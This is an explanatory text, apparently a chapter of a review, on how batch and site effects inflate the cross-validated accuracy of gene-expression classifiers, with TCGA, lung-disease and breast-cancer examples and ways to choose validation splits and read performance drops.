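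Balanced accuracy fell from 0.947 with random folds to 0.920 with site-grouped folds, a moderate loss of 0.027. The assignment of sites to folds is partly arbitrary, so Chowdhury and Kamal repeated the analysis with four more assignments. Across all five, the loss ranged from 0.010 to 0.027, with the largest from the original assignment. Gene selection was also less consistent with site-grouped folds. Two training sets shared 64–72% of the genes chosen in either, compared with 74–83% with random folds.

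Only three cancers had a statistically significant change in recall, the share of a cancer's tumours that the classifier names correctly:

| Cancer | Recall, random folds | Recall, site-grouped folds |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Rectal | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 1.00 | 0 |
| Adrenocortical (for comparison) | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The zero for leukaemia does not measure the classifier's ability, because all of TCGA's leukaemia samples came from one site. When that site was in the test fold, the training data contained no leukaemia. The same would happen with any split of TCGA by site, so no such split can test this cancer.

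Almost all the errors on colon and rectal tumours were confusions between the two. The classifier labelled 151 colon tumours as rectal and 89 rectal tumours as colon. Balanced accuracy, the average recall over the 32 cancers other than leukaemia, fell by 0.026. Recall fell by 0.27 for colon cancer and 0.35 for rectal cancer, which together account for (0.27 + 0.35) / 32 = 0.019 of that loss, or about three quarters. Without these two cancers and leukaemia, the loss was between 0.003 and 0.008 under all five assignments. Recall for every other testable cancer changed by less than 0.05.

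Colon and rectal cancer appeared fairly easy to tell apart with random folds, where recall for the two averaged 0.77. On sites absent from training, the average fell to 0.46, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Under other assignments of sites, recall for colon cancer fell less, by 0 to 0.27, but recall for rectal cancer always fell by at least 0.25.

*Colon And Rectal Cancer the Same* (R&D World, 2012) reported that TCGA's researchers had found the same pattern of genomic alterations wherever in the colon or rectum a tumour arose, and had concluded that the two cancers could be grouped as one. If the tumours are that similar, the contributing hospital's signature may be one of the few differences between them in TCGA, and a classifier trained to separate them will tend to use it.

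### What could have caused the loss

Chowdhury and Kamal caution that the loss may be technical or biological. The classifier may have learned differences in how each hospital froze, shipped or processed its tumours, or differences between the hospitals' patients. Site-grouped folds remove both signals at once. Either would inflate the score from random folds, because neither has to hold at another hospital, but only the technical signal is a laboratory artefact.

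Losing training data may also account for part of the drop. One of the 13 rectal codes supplied 44% of the rectal tumours, so holding it out removed nearly half of the classifier's rectal training examples. Chowdhury and Kamal point to adrenocortical cancer as evidence that this need not matter much, since recall there did not change although a single code held 90% of the tumours. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because adrenocortical tumours probably look so different from the other 32 cancers that a few examples suffice, whereas any real difference between colon and rectal tumours must be subtle and would take many examples to learn. Removing the same number of rectal tumours at random, regardless of site, and measuring how far recall falls could separate the two explanations.

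The small loss in the other 30 cancers could be an underestimate for a different reason. There are more site codes than processing batches, so some batches must hold tumours from several sites. When a site moves to the test fold, tumours from the same batch can remain in the training data, and a batch identifies the cancer as surely as a site code does. Grouping the folds by both site and batch would remove that clue too.

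### When a predictable site matters

A batch probe tests whether the site's signature is present in the profiles, while comparing random with site-grouped folds measures how much a classifier gains from that signature. A probe can score high even when the classifier gains little. In the worked model with two features, a probe would score about 98% however closely batch and label match, but the classifier does not use the batch feature when batch and label are unrelated and relies on it heavily when they match completely.

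Even a classifier that gives weight to the batch may still be accurate without it. Suppose that batch and label match completely in the training data, as site and cancer type do in TCGA, but the biological feature is ten times as strong as before (5y plus noise instead of 0.5y). The weights are then 5 for the biology and 2 for the batch. A case from the other batch has an average score of 5 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 21, with a standard deviation of √(25 + 4), about 5.4, so the classifier is almost always right. With the original weak feature, the average score is 0.5 × 0.5 − 2 × 2 = −3.75, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and only 3% of such cases are classified correctly. Most pairs of cancers in TCGA resemble the strong version, though colon and rectal cancer resemble the weak one.

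The loss in accuracy also depends on the type of model. Chowdhury and Kamal ran the same comparison with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. With colon cancer, rectal cancer and leukaemia excluded, LightGBM lost 0.030 in balanced accuracy, while logistic regression lost 0.008 under the same assignment of sites. Both models used the same profiles, which contained the same site signatures. LightGBM lost more under all five assignments, but reliance on site may not explain the whole difference, because decision trees may also lose more accuracy when there is less training data.

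How accurately a model can identify the hospital from a histology slide is a poor guide to how much performance other models lose at unfamiliar hospitals. Howard's team could identify the hospital almost perfectly in all six cancers. They then trained models to predict 58 clinical and molecular features and tested them on slides from familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average when the hospitals were unfamiliar, but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291.

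A probe score near chance is more informative, provided that the probe is strong and is given exactly the same input as the classifier. For example, Dawood's result is reassuring about a model that predicts survival from the 200 gene groups, but not about one trained on the 5,676 genes behind them. The result also applies only to the variable that the probe was trained to predict, so the plate may still be predictable from the profiles even if the hospital is not.

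## Choosing a split: random, by batch or by study

On TCGA data, Chowdhury and Kamal's classifier scored lower with site-grouped folds than with random ones. Both scores can be correct. Random folds estimate accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data, while site-grouped folds estimate it at other hospitals, so the right split depends on where the classifier will be used.

### Six ways to divide the samples

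The table lists the common splits, roughly from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Split | What the score estimates | Shortcuts that can still raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy on more samples from the same batches | Any batch signature associated with the label |
| Grouped by batch | Accuracy on a new plate or run at the same laboratories | Hospital signatures; kits and machines that many batches share |
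| Grouped by site | Accuracy at a new hospital in the same project | Shared central processing; differences in how every site collected cases and controls |
| By date, training on earlier samples | Accuracy on future samples from the same sites | Site signatures that persist over time |
| Leave-one-study-out | Accuracy in a new study of the same disease | Differences between cases and controls that recur across studies, such as age or treatment |
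| Sealed later cohort | Accuracy of the finished model in one new group of patients | Anything the cohort's design has in common with the training data |

The order is only rough. If a laboratory changed its reagents halfway through a project, a split by date may be harder than a split by site.

Under any of these splits, all samples from one patient belong on the same side. In the first experiments of *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*, which used brain recordings, the same person or site could appear in both the training and test data. The same sample can also appear in more than one study. In a doctoral thesis comparing prediction methods on eight breast cancer datasets, Bernau had to remove samples from one dataset because they also appeared in another.

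A sealed cohort differs from the other splits because the team can use it only once. Analysts can rerun leave-one-study-out validation with ten versions of a model and report the best, but they have then used the test studies to choose the model. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* reports a test on a sealed cohort. The team had classifiers for detecting breast cancer from platelet RNA, but their multicentre data contained a clear batch effect by hospital. They then collected blood from 37 new patients and 36 controls of similar age at one centre, using the same protocol. They processed and classified the samples blind, and an independent third party linked the predictions to the diagnoses. The two classifiers had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54. With so few people, the 95% interval for the first ran from 0.42 to 0.69, which rules out a good test but not a weak signal.

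Random splits remain the usual choice. *Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood Cancers*, a review, found that 82% of studies used repeated random splitting and that fewer validated on external data. It called the wide use of repeated random splitting encouraging. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging all batches and then splitting them.

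### How the bias of random splits grows with confounding

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, measured the error of random splits in simulated data with known answers. They drew samples from the gene-expression data of a colon cancer trial and divided them equally into two groups representing control and treated patients. In the "null" datasets, no gene differed between the groups, so an unbiased test should give an error rate of 50%. In other datasets, they made some genes truly different.

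They then divided the training samples into two artificial batches and altered many genes in one of them. Confounding had four levels, from none, where each batch held equal numbers of both groups, to full, where each batch held only one group. For each setting, they created ten datasets and trained four kinds of classifier: random forests, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and logistic regression. They compared the cross-validation error with the error on separate, balanced data without a batch effect.

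On the null datasets, which had no real difference between groups, the error on separate data stayed near 50% at every level of confounding. The cross-validated error was also about 50% when batch and group were unrelated, but it fell as confounding increased and reached zero under full confounding. The four kinds of classifier behaved alike.

Cross-validation was less biased when the groups really differed. It then had no visible bias under no or intermediate confounding, and badly overestimated performance only at the higher levels. Gene selection with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks genes one at a time, picked more batch-affected genes than selection with the lasso, which weighs all genes together and tends to keep those uncorrelated with each other.

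Soneson and colleagues then repeated the analysis after applying ComBat to the whole training dataset. Where confounding was low and some genes truly differed, ComBat improved the classifiers, and cross-validation still estimated their performance fairly well. But in the null datasets with intermediate or strong confounding, the cross-validated error was still too low. The team had set ComBat to preserve differences between the groups, as users normally do. When batch and group partly coincide, some of the batch effect looks like a group difference, and ComBat preserves that too.

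Under full confounding, batch and group were identical, so ComBat could not be told to preserve group differences. It made each gene's average equal in the two batches, and cross-validation then often gave an error far above 50%. To see why, suppose each group has 50 samples and a gene averages exactly zero in both groups after correction. If the 40 treated samples used for training happen to average +0.1, the ten held-out ones must average −0.4 to keep the group's average at zero. The classifier learns to associate high readings with treatment, so it tends to misclassify the held-out treated samples, whose readings are low on average.

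These were simulations, and the separate test data had no batch effects, unlike data from a real new hospital. But *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification* reached a similar conclusion for microarray data with confounded handling effects. Cross-validation overestimated performance with all three normalisation methods tested, even though normalisation could improve the classifier itself.

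### Training within a single batch

Grouped splits work because a classifier cannot learn to use a difference that is absent from its training data. In the two-feature model from the first section, feature 2 equals 2b plus noise. If an analyst trains only on batch +1, feature 2 averages 2 for both cases and controls. With enough samples, its weight is therefore zero, and the classifier uses only feature 1, the biological feature.

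In the other batch, the difference in feature 1 between a random case and a random control has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The case therefore scores higher with probability Φ(1/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives an AUC of 0.76. Feature 1 alone cannot give a higher AUC anywhere. The classifier trained on both batches had twice as much data but reached an AUC of only 0.67 in a new laboratory.

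This approach needs batches that contain both classes. Here each batch is 90% one class and 10% the other, which is enough. Under full confounding, each batch contains only one class, so no single batch is enough to train a classifier.

### The cross-study validation matrix

With any number of studies, an analyst can train a separate model on each study and test it on each of the others. The results form a square table, the cross-study validation matrix, in which entry (i, j) is the performance of the model trained on study i and tested on study j. The diagonal entries can hold ordinary cross-validation scores for each study.

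Bernau computed such matrices for six algorithms that predict how long breast cancer patients remain free of metastases. The scores were concordance indices, the counterpart of the AUC for survival times. A concordance index is the probability that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who relapses first. Models trained on either of two small American datasets, CAL and MSK, did little better than chance on other datasets, and models trained on other datasets did little better than chance on these two. Cross-validation within MSK did not reveal this problem for two of the algorithms, which appeared to predict fairly well there. Bernau suggests that the two datasets may stand out because they had fewer patients, larger tumours or more cancers that had spread to lymph nodes, but could not confirm this.

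An analyst can summarise the matrix in several ways:

- The mean of a row, without the diagonal, measures how well models trained on that study transfer to others.
- The mean of a column measures how easy that study is to predict from outside.
- The mean or median of all the off-diagonal entries gives one score for the algorithm.

Bernau prefers the median because, on the real data, the mean ranked the SuperPC algorithm first, largely because of its results when trained on the outlying studies. The median resists outlying studies only while they affect fewer than half of the entries. With eight studies there are 56 off-diagonal entries, and 26 of them involve the two outliers, CAL or MSK. A third outlier would have raised that number to 36, more than half, and the median would have reflected the failures.

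The choice of split can also change which algorithm looks best. In simulated collections based on the same eight studies, the CoxBoost algorithm ranked two places higher in cross-validation than in cross-study validation. With CAL and MSK removed, the ranking from cross-study validation had a typical correlation of 0.8 with the true ranking, compared with 0.6 for cross-validation.

Leave-one-study-out validation trains on all the studies but one and tests on the one left out, so eight studies give eight scores instead of 56. It gives the better estimate for a team that plans to release a model trained on all its data, since each tested model is trained on nearly all of that data. However, merging the training studies can bring back confounding. If one study supplied most of the cases and another most of the controls, a classifier can fit the merged data by learning to tell those studies apart,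 which cannot happen when each model trains on one study. The matrix also shows which pairs of studies disagree, while a low leave-one-study-out score could come from the held-out study or a poor training study.

### Deciding which studies are outliers

Leaving out an outlying study raises the average score, so the analyst needs a rule that prevents dropping studies just to get a better result. Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods*, propose grouping the studies by their rows and columns in the matrix. An outlier then forms its own cluster, so it stays in the analysis without affecting the scores within the main cluster.

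Their method has two stages. The first estimates how much each entry would vary by chance. The analyst resamples the patients of every study with replacement, retrains and retests all the models, and repeats this many times. The second stage fits the model

Z(s, v) = μ(C(s), C(v)) + ε(s, v)

Here Z(s, v) is the score of a model trained on study s and tested on study v, C(s) is the cluster that contains study s, μ is the expected score for the clusters containing s and v, and ε is the chance variation from the first stage. A Dirichlet process prior allows any number of clusters, from one to a separate cluster for each study, and the data then determine how probable each grouping is. Trippa and colleagues leave out the diagonal scores because batch effects may inflate them.

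The team tested the method on nine simulated studies in three clusters that differed in measurement error. Over 500 simulations, an average of 1.63 studies had to change clusters for the estimated grouping to match the true one. Real studies also differ in size, and because a model trained on more patients usually does better, the clusters could reflect only size. For six ovarian cancer studies with at least 110 patients each, the team therefore trained every model on 110 randomly chosen patients.

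The best grouping of those six studies put two in one cluster and four in the other, but a single cluster of all six had a probability above 0.15. The two were grouped separately because survival was easier to predict in them, and there was no sign that either cluster produced poor models. Evidence for separate clusters was stronger among four lung cancer studies, where averaging over the whole matrix would have hidden the division.

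The method groups studies by performance, so it does not show why a study differs from the others. It is reasonable to leave out a study with faulty measurements. But if a study differs because its patients are unusual, they may resemble patients at the next hospital to use the test, and leaving the study out would make the estimate too optimistic.

### Pooling scores from different batches

Even with properly grouped folds, an analyst can reintroduce the batch effect when computing the AUC. Suppose the two-feature model now covers 40 laboratories of equal size. Half use one reagent kit (b = +1) and half use another (b = −1). As before, b matches the label in 90% of samples. The analyst leaves out one laboratory at a time, but other laboratories with the same kit stay in the training data, so the classifier still learns weights of about 0.50 and 0.66.

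Every sample in the held-out laboratory has the same b, and the AUC there is 0.67. If the analyst merges the scores of all 40 laboratories and computes one AUC, 81% of the case-control pairs have a case measured with one kit and a control measured with the other. The kit alone separates nearly all of those pairs. The merged AUC is 0.93, the same as with random folds, although no laboratory was in both the training and test data of any fold.

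Merging can also lower the AUC. In the two-batch example, a model is trained in each batch and tested in the other. Classifiers often output log-odds, which include the share of cases in the training data. A model trained in batch +1, where 90% of samples are cases, adds ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to each score, and a model trained in batch −1 subtracts 2.2. The samples from batch −1, mostly controls, therefore receive the higher scores. The AUC is 0.76 within each batch but 0.15 after merging.

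*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) describes a milder form of this problem in cross-validation that leaves out one sample at a time. Removing a case slightly lowers the proportion of cases in the training data, so a model whose predictions stay close to the training average gives that case a slightly lower score. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. The effect was much smaller on published biological data. For predicting complications of cancer immunotherapy, for example, correcting the bias raised the AUC from 0.817 to 0.833.

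They correct for this by removing one more training sample, with the opposite label to the held-out one, so that every training set has the same share of cases. They advise against normalising the scores by the training average, which overestimated performance for some models. Holding out a whole batch can change the training set's share of cases far more than holding out a single sample, and balancing the training sets would not remove a kit's offset. For grouped folds, it is safer to compute the AUC separately in each held-out batch and then average the results.

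*Machine learning approaches to predict lupus disease activity from gene expression data* trained classifiers on one of three studies and tested them on the other two, then pooled the predicted probabilities from the different studies before computing measures such as sensitivity.

The average of per-batch AUCs does not change when all the scores in a batch shift by the same amount. If every hospital will use the same threshold, the analyst should therefore also report balanced accuracy at that threshold for each batch.

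### Keeping selection and tuning inside the folds

Grouping the test folds gives a reliable score only if the test samples play no part in building the model. Soneson and colleagues used nested cross-validation for this, in which an outer loop sets aside test samples and an inner loop divides the remaining samples again to choose the number of genes and the classifier's settings. They selected genes afresh in every training set and scaled the test samples with the means and standard deviations of the training samples.

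When the outer folds are grouped, the inner folds should be grouped in the same way. Random inner folds favour settings that exploit batch differences, even if the outer score later shows that they generalise poorly. Nested grouping needs at least three batches, because holding out one of two leaves a single batch for the inner folds.

The measure used for tuning also matters. Suppose the analyst of the 40 laboratories must choose between a classifier with both features and one with feature 1 alone. With merged scores from the inner folds, the classifier with both features looks better, at 0.93 against 0.76. AUCs computed within each laboratory are higher for feature 1 alone, at 0.76 against 0.67, and so lead the analyst to the better classifier. Austin and colleagues found that merging can distort tuning even in nested cross-validation, where it leads to the choice of models with too little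 regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small.

Normalisation is easy to overlook because it does not use the labels. If an analyst normalises samples together, the prediction for one patient depends on who else was in the group, a problem that *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* calls test-set bias. A clinic that tests one patient at a time cannot normalise samples this way, so the analyst has to set the procedure for new samples before the test.

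### Missing classes, unequal folds and smaller training sets

Grouped folds cannot test a class that comes from a single site, such as leukaemia in TCGA. Nor can an AUC be computed for a held-out site that has only cases, because it needs controls to compare them with. Combining that site with one that has only controls makes an AUC computable, but every comparison is then between sites, so the AUC can again reflect the site signature instead of the disease. Case-only sites are better reported separately, giving only the share of cases that the classifier detected.

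Hospitals also vary in size. A simple average of their AUCs gives a hospital with five cases as much influence as one with 500, while weighting by the number of patients lets one large hospital dominate. The simple average is better for judging how a classifier performs at a typical hospital. The weighted average is better for judging how it performs for a typical patient, provided that the hospitals using it will have a similar mix of sizes to those tested. Reporting the AUC for every hospital lets readers judge both.

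Holding out a large site also shrinks the training set, so a fair comparison with random folds uses training sets of the same size and class balance. Trippa and colleagues matched training set size in their ovarian cancer analysis.

### Why the number of studies limits precision

A large number of patients cannot make up for a small number of studies. Suppose that a classifier's true AUC averages 0.76 but varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.08. With 50 cases and 50 controls in a study, chance adds a standard deviation of about 0.05 to the measured AUC. With 500 of each, it adds only 0.015. The variance of the average is the sum of the two variances divided by the number of studies, which gives these 95% intervals:

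| Studies | Patients in each | Total patients | Interval around the average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | ±0.12 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | ±0.10 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±0.04 |

Adding 15 small studies narrows the interval by almost two thirds, while recruiting ten times as many patients at the same five sites hardly narrows it. The calculation treats the results as independent, but the training sets overlap in leave-one-study-out validation, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

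A cross-study validation matrix has the same limit. Eight studies give 56 entries, but each study contributes to 14 of them, so the sample is still only eight studies. For one algorithm, Bernau reports a correlation of −0.33 between cross-validation scores and how well models trained on other studies predicted the same studies. That correlation excludes CAL and MSK, which leaves six points, too few to distinguish it from zero.

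## What gene-expression predictors lose in a new study

Gene-expression predictors usually score lower in a new study than in cross-validation. The loss ranges from almost none to nearly all of their accuracy, and learning batch instead of biology is only one possible cause. Two projects published in 2014 measured the loss systematically, one for diagnosing lung disease and the other for predicting breast cancer relapse.

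### Lung disease across 26 studies

Ma, Sung and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the Effect of Inter-Study Variability on Estimating Prediction Error*, collected 1,470 microarray profiles of normal lung and five lung diseases from 26 studies. They used arrays from a single manufacturer and reprocessed the raw data with one program, which removed two known sources of variation. They trained classifiers to identify each profile's condition and compared ten-fold random-split cross-validation with leave-one-study-out validation. The table shows how much recall for each condition fell from the first test to the second.

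| Condition | Studies | Samples | Loss of recall, support vector machine | Loss of recall, gene-pair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 3 | 70 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4 | 63 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Large cell lung cancer | 4 | 49 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Squamous cell lung cancer | 7 | 239 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 14 | 580 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Normal lung | 17 | 469 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

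The loss was 0.07 or less for every condition with at least seven studies. For asthma, the support vector machine's loss of 0.76 means that it recognised at most 24% of the samples from an unfamiliar study, compared with 17% for guessing among six conditions. The gene-pair classifier compares the expression of two genes within the same sample, so its predictions do not change if a laboratory's readings are uniformly high or low. Its loss was almost as large, which suggests that uniform shifts were not the main problem.

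The way doctors took the samples may have contributed. The asthma samples came from brushing or washing the airways through a bronchoscope, while the cancer samples came from surgery. If each of the three asthma studies used only brushing or only washing, one study used a different method from the other two, so leaving it out meant training on one kind of asthma sample and testing on the other.

Asthma also differs from adenocarcinoma in more than the number of studies, so the table is not enough to show that adding studies closes the gap. Ma's team varied the number of studies separately for adenocarcinoma, squamous cell cancer and normal lung. With two studies of a condition, recall in the held-out study was far below the cross-validated figure. Recall rose towards that figure as they added studies, though each one helped less than the last. Adding studies also adds samples, but extra samples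 improve recall in both tests, so the narrowing gap is better evidence for the value of diverse studies than the rise in recall alone.

The team repeated the comparison on RNA sequencing data from four studies of adenocarcinoma and normal lung. Classifiers trained on a single study recognised 94% of adenocarcinomas in the other studies, compared with 96% in cross-validation. They recognised only 56% of normal samples in new studies, so balanced accuracy was about 75%. A classifier that labels most unfamiliar samples as cancer would produce the same two recall figures. Study and tissue type were also confounded, since TCGA supplied only tumours (448) and another study supplied only normal samples (132). Training on normal samples from two studies instead of one raised recall for normal tissue to 68%, still well below the 98% in cross-validation.

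### Breast cancer relapse across eight studies

Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, applied the cross-study validation matrix to the relapse-prediction algorithms and eight breast cancer datasets described in the previous section. Every algorithm scored higher in cross-validation than in cross-study validation. Bernau (2014), in *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data*, puts the difference at about 0.06 on the concordance index, excluding the outlying datasets CAL and MSK.

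A difference of 0.06 in the concordance index can correspond to a doubling of the hazard ratio. Suppose half of the patients are at high risk and half at low risk, and a model identifies the two groups perfectly. Let r be the hazard ratio, which is the relapse rate in the high-risk group divided by the rate in the low-risk group. Half of all pairs of patients come from the same group, so the model ties them, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. In the other pairs, the high-risk patient relapses first with probability r/(1 + r). The concordance index is therefore 0.25 + 0.5r/(1 + r), which is 0.61 for a hazard ratio of 2.7 and 0.67 for a ratio of 5.4.

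Bernau also simulated 1,000 collections of eight studies, combining real expression profiles with artificial survival times. The concordance index averaged about 0.65 in cross-validation and 0.55 in other studies. Since chance is 0.5, the models lost about two thirds of their apparent predictive power. Models tested on new simulated patients from the training study scored slightly higher than in cross-validation, so cross-validation had not overestimated performance within that study. Performance dropped in other studies because the models had learned relationships that did not hold there.

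This also helps explain why the algorithms changed rank. Ridge regression fits a separate weight to every gene, while Plusminus mostly learns whether each gene raises or lowers the risk. In the simulated cross-validation, ridge regression was consistently ahead of Plusminus, but its lead disappeared in other studies. CoxBoost, which builds up its weights in many small steps, also did relatively worse there. Finely adjusted weights help only in studies where the same weights are correct. Bernau knew the true risk scores in the simulated data, and the models' scores typically correlated with them at 0.6 in the training study but only 0.2 in other studies.

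The changes in rank are easy to overinterpret, because the algorithms differed much less from each other than cross-validation did from cross-study validation. On the real data, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.6 when Bernau summarised each matrix by its median, which means that three of the 15 pairs formed by the six algorithms were in reversed order. When Bernau used the upper quartile instead, the correlation was 0.07, or seven reversed pairs.

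### Which differences between studies cause the loss

Studies differ in many ways at once, so real data rarely show which difference lowered the score. Zhang, Bernau and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of different sources of heterogeneity on loss of accuracy*, used simulations in which they could remove the differences one at a time. In Bernau's earlier version of this kind of simulation, the relapse rate of a patient in study i with expression profile x is

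λᵢ(t | x) = λᵢ₀(t) exp(βᵢ · x)

Here λᵢ₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the relapse rate over time for a patient whose weighted sum of gene readings is zero. The vector βᵢ contains the weights that connect each gene to the risk. The baseline hazard, the weights and the profiles x can all differ between studies.

Parmigiani (2018), in *Validation and Replicability of Prediction Algorithms in Oncology*, a presentation by one of the team, lists the steps in order:

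- Rebalancing the covariates gave the studies a similar mix of clinical characteristics.
- Filtering the genes dealt with differences in which genes rise and fall together. Batch, platform and the share of tumour cells in a sample can all cause such differences.
- Using the same hazard gave every study the same λ₀.
- Using the same model also gave every study the same β, so that each gene had the same relationship to the outcome everywhere.

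Rebalancing the patients and reducing the differences in gene correlations recovered very little of the lost accuracy. The baseline hazard could not have mattered much either, because it multiplies every patient's risk by the same factor and so barely changes their ranking. Using the same model greatly reduced the loss. Zhang's team found this pattern in simulations based on microarray, RNA sequencing and gut microbiome studies.

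Why the weights differ between studies remained unexplained. Treatment may be one reason, since a gene that predicts the response to hormone therapy should predict relapse only among patients who receive it. Four of Bernau's eight datasets covered patients who had no hormone therapy or chemotherapy after surgery, although Bernau saw no obvious effect of treatment on accuracy in other studies. Zhang and colleagues suggest unmeasured confounding, which would include a batch shortcut. If one hospital in a study treated sicker patients, genes that carry its batch signature would receive weights that are wrong everywhere else. Batch effects could therefore still be responsible even though gene correlations contributed little. That finding suggests that batch effects do more harm when they are associated with the outcome than when they only distort the measurements.

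The simulations probably overstate how much the true relationships differ. Bernau estimated each study's "true" weights from real data on 57 to 507 patients and thousands of genes, so even two random halves of the same study would give different weights. In several simulated studies, the weights estimated from the largest dataset predicted no better than chance, and some of that failure must come from estimation error. Giving every study the same weights removes this error along with any real differences.

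Results for ovarian cancer also suggest that standard batch correction solves only a small part of the problem. Parmigiani presents tests of 14 published survival models in ten datasets. The average hazard ratio, where 1 means no predictive value, ranged from 1.81 in the easiest dataset to 1.04 in the hardest. Batch correction with ComBat changed no model's combined hazard ratio by more than 0.07. ComBat rescales the readings, but it cannot make a gene that predicts survival in one group of patients predict it in another.

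### A subtype panel in 3,273 new tumours

Classifiers that identify a tumour's type or subtype tend to transfer better than those that predict its course. *Prediction potential of candidate biomarker sets identified and validated on gene expression* reports that rules for predicting oestrogen receptor status in breast cancer also worked in another dataset from the same microarray platform. Its authors did not test relapse prediction across datasets because it was already poor within one dataset.

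Chowdhury and Kamal ran a much larger test of this kind alongside their site-grouped analysis of TCGA. They trained classifiers on 797 TCGA breast tumours to assign one of five molecular subtypes, then applied them to 3,273 tumours from SCAN-B, a population-based breast cancer project. SCAN-B had used a different processing pipeline and had measured only 41 or 42 of the 50 genes ranked highest in TCGA, depending on the version of the panel. Chowdhury and Kamal replaced the missing genes, most of which did not code for proteins, with the next genes in the ranking and standardised each gene separately within each cohort.

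Logistic regression on the new gene panel reached a balanced accuracy of 0.855 on SCAN-B. A perfect score was unrealistic because both projects had defined the subtypes with a separate set of 50 genes, called PAM50. Even a logistic regression trained on the PAM50 genes reached only 0.876, which is 0.021 higher. The new panel's classifier had its lowest recall, 0.79, on HER2-enriched tumours, and it often misclassified luminal A tumours as normal-like.

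LightGBM, the decision-tree program, reached only 0.789 with the new panel and 0.809 with the PAM50 genes. It had also lost more than logistic regression at unfamiliar TCGA sites. Decision trees split samples at fixed cut-offs, so a small shift in a gene's readings can send a sample down a different branch, but it changes the weighted sum in logistic regression only slightly. Chowdhury and Kamal did not tune either model, however, so tuning might have helped LightGBM transfer better. *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection* tested predictors between cell lines and tumours and between cancer types, and found no strong evidence that simpler models generalise better. Its authors recommend testing generalisation directly where possible and otherwise choosing the model with the best cross-validated performance.

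Accuracy also varied within SCAN-B. Logistic regression scored 0.915 on the 304 tumours sequenced on a NextSeq machine and 0.849 on the 2,969 sequenced on a HiSeq (95% interval for the difference, 0.022 to 0.106). All 11 models that Chowdhury and Kamal tested did better on the NextSeq tumours. The two groups had almost the same mix of subtypes, ages and tumour grades, so the likely cause is the machine or some other difference in processing. The models could not have learned a shortcut from these machines, because they were trained only on TCGA data. A simple offset between the machines is also a poor explanation. It should have lowered accuracy on the NextSeq tumours, because HiSeq tumours made up 91% of the cohort and so largely determined the standardisation.

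Other TCGA classifiers have lost more accuracy in new studies. In a table of earlier work, Chowdhury and Kamal list a deep network by Divate and colleagues whose accuracy fell from 97% in TCGA to 91% in 2,085 samples from another cancer consortium. A network by Zhao and colleagues, trained on 18,217 tumours of 32 types, was 87% accurate in one clinical cohort and 72% accurate in another.

### How to interpret a drop

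An analyst can check several ordinary explanations for a drop before suspecting a batch shortcut.

Training size is the easiest explanation to check, by repeating the random split with training sets as small as those in the leave-one-study-out test. In the lung data, ten-fold cross-validation trained on 63 of the 70 asthma samples, while holding out one of the three studies reduced this to an average of about 47. That reduction could explain a small loss but is unlikely to explain one of 0.76. For adenocarcinoma, the two tests used almost the same number of training samples.

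AUC can also fall because of case mix, since a new study may contain patients who are harder to classify. Suppose that a score has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and that it averages 1 point higher in early-stage cancer than in healthy people and 3 points higher in late-stage cancer. The AUC is 0.76 for early cases and 0.98 for late ones. If half the cases in the training study are early, the overall AUC is 0.87. If 90% of the cases in the new study are early, it is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.78. The AUC has fallen by 0.09 even though the classifier works exactly as well for each kind of patient. To correct for this, the analyst computes the AUC for each stage in the training study and averages the results using the new study's proportions. The mix of controls needs the same correction, since people with other lung diseases are harder to distinguish from lung cancer patients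 than healthy volunteers are.

The two studies may also define their labels differently. One may confirm every diagnosis with a biopsy while the other relies on hospital records. If a random 10% of the people labelled as cases in the new study are really controls, and 10% of the labelled controls are really cases, a randomly chosen pair has two correct labels with probability 0.81 and two wrong ones with probability 0.01. In the remaining 18% of pairs, both people truly belong to the same group, so the classifier is right half the time. A true AUC of A therefore appears as

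0.81A + 0.01(1 − A) + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.8A + 0.1

The 0.78 from the previous example would appear as about 0.73. If a classifier's AUC is 0.87 in one study and 0.73 in another, batch effects might therefore not have caused any of the drop. When certain genes define the label, as in SCAN-B, the score of a model trained on those genes is a practical upper limit.

A fall in balanced accuracy raises a different question, namely whether the classifier has lost its ranking or only its calibration. A calibrated model is one whose predicted probabilities match reality, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the disease. If the AUC holds up while balanced accuracy falls, the ranking is intact and the threshold is probably wrong for the new study. The analyst can then use some labelled samples from that study to fit

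new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A value of a other than zero corrects a uniform shift, and a value of b below 1 corrects predictions that are too extreme. Neither correction changes the AUC as long as b is positive.

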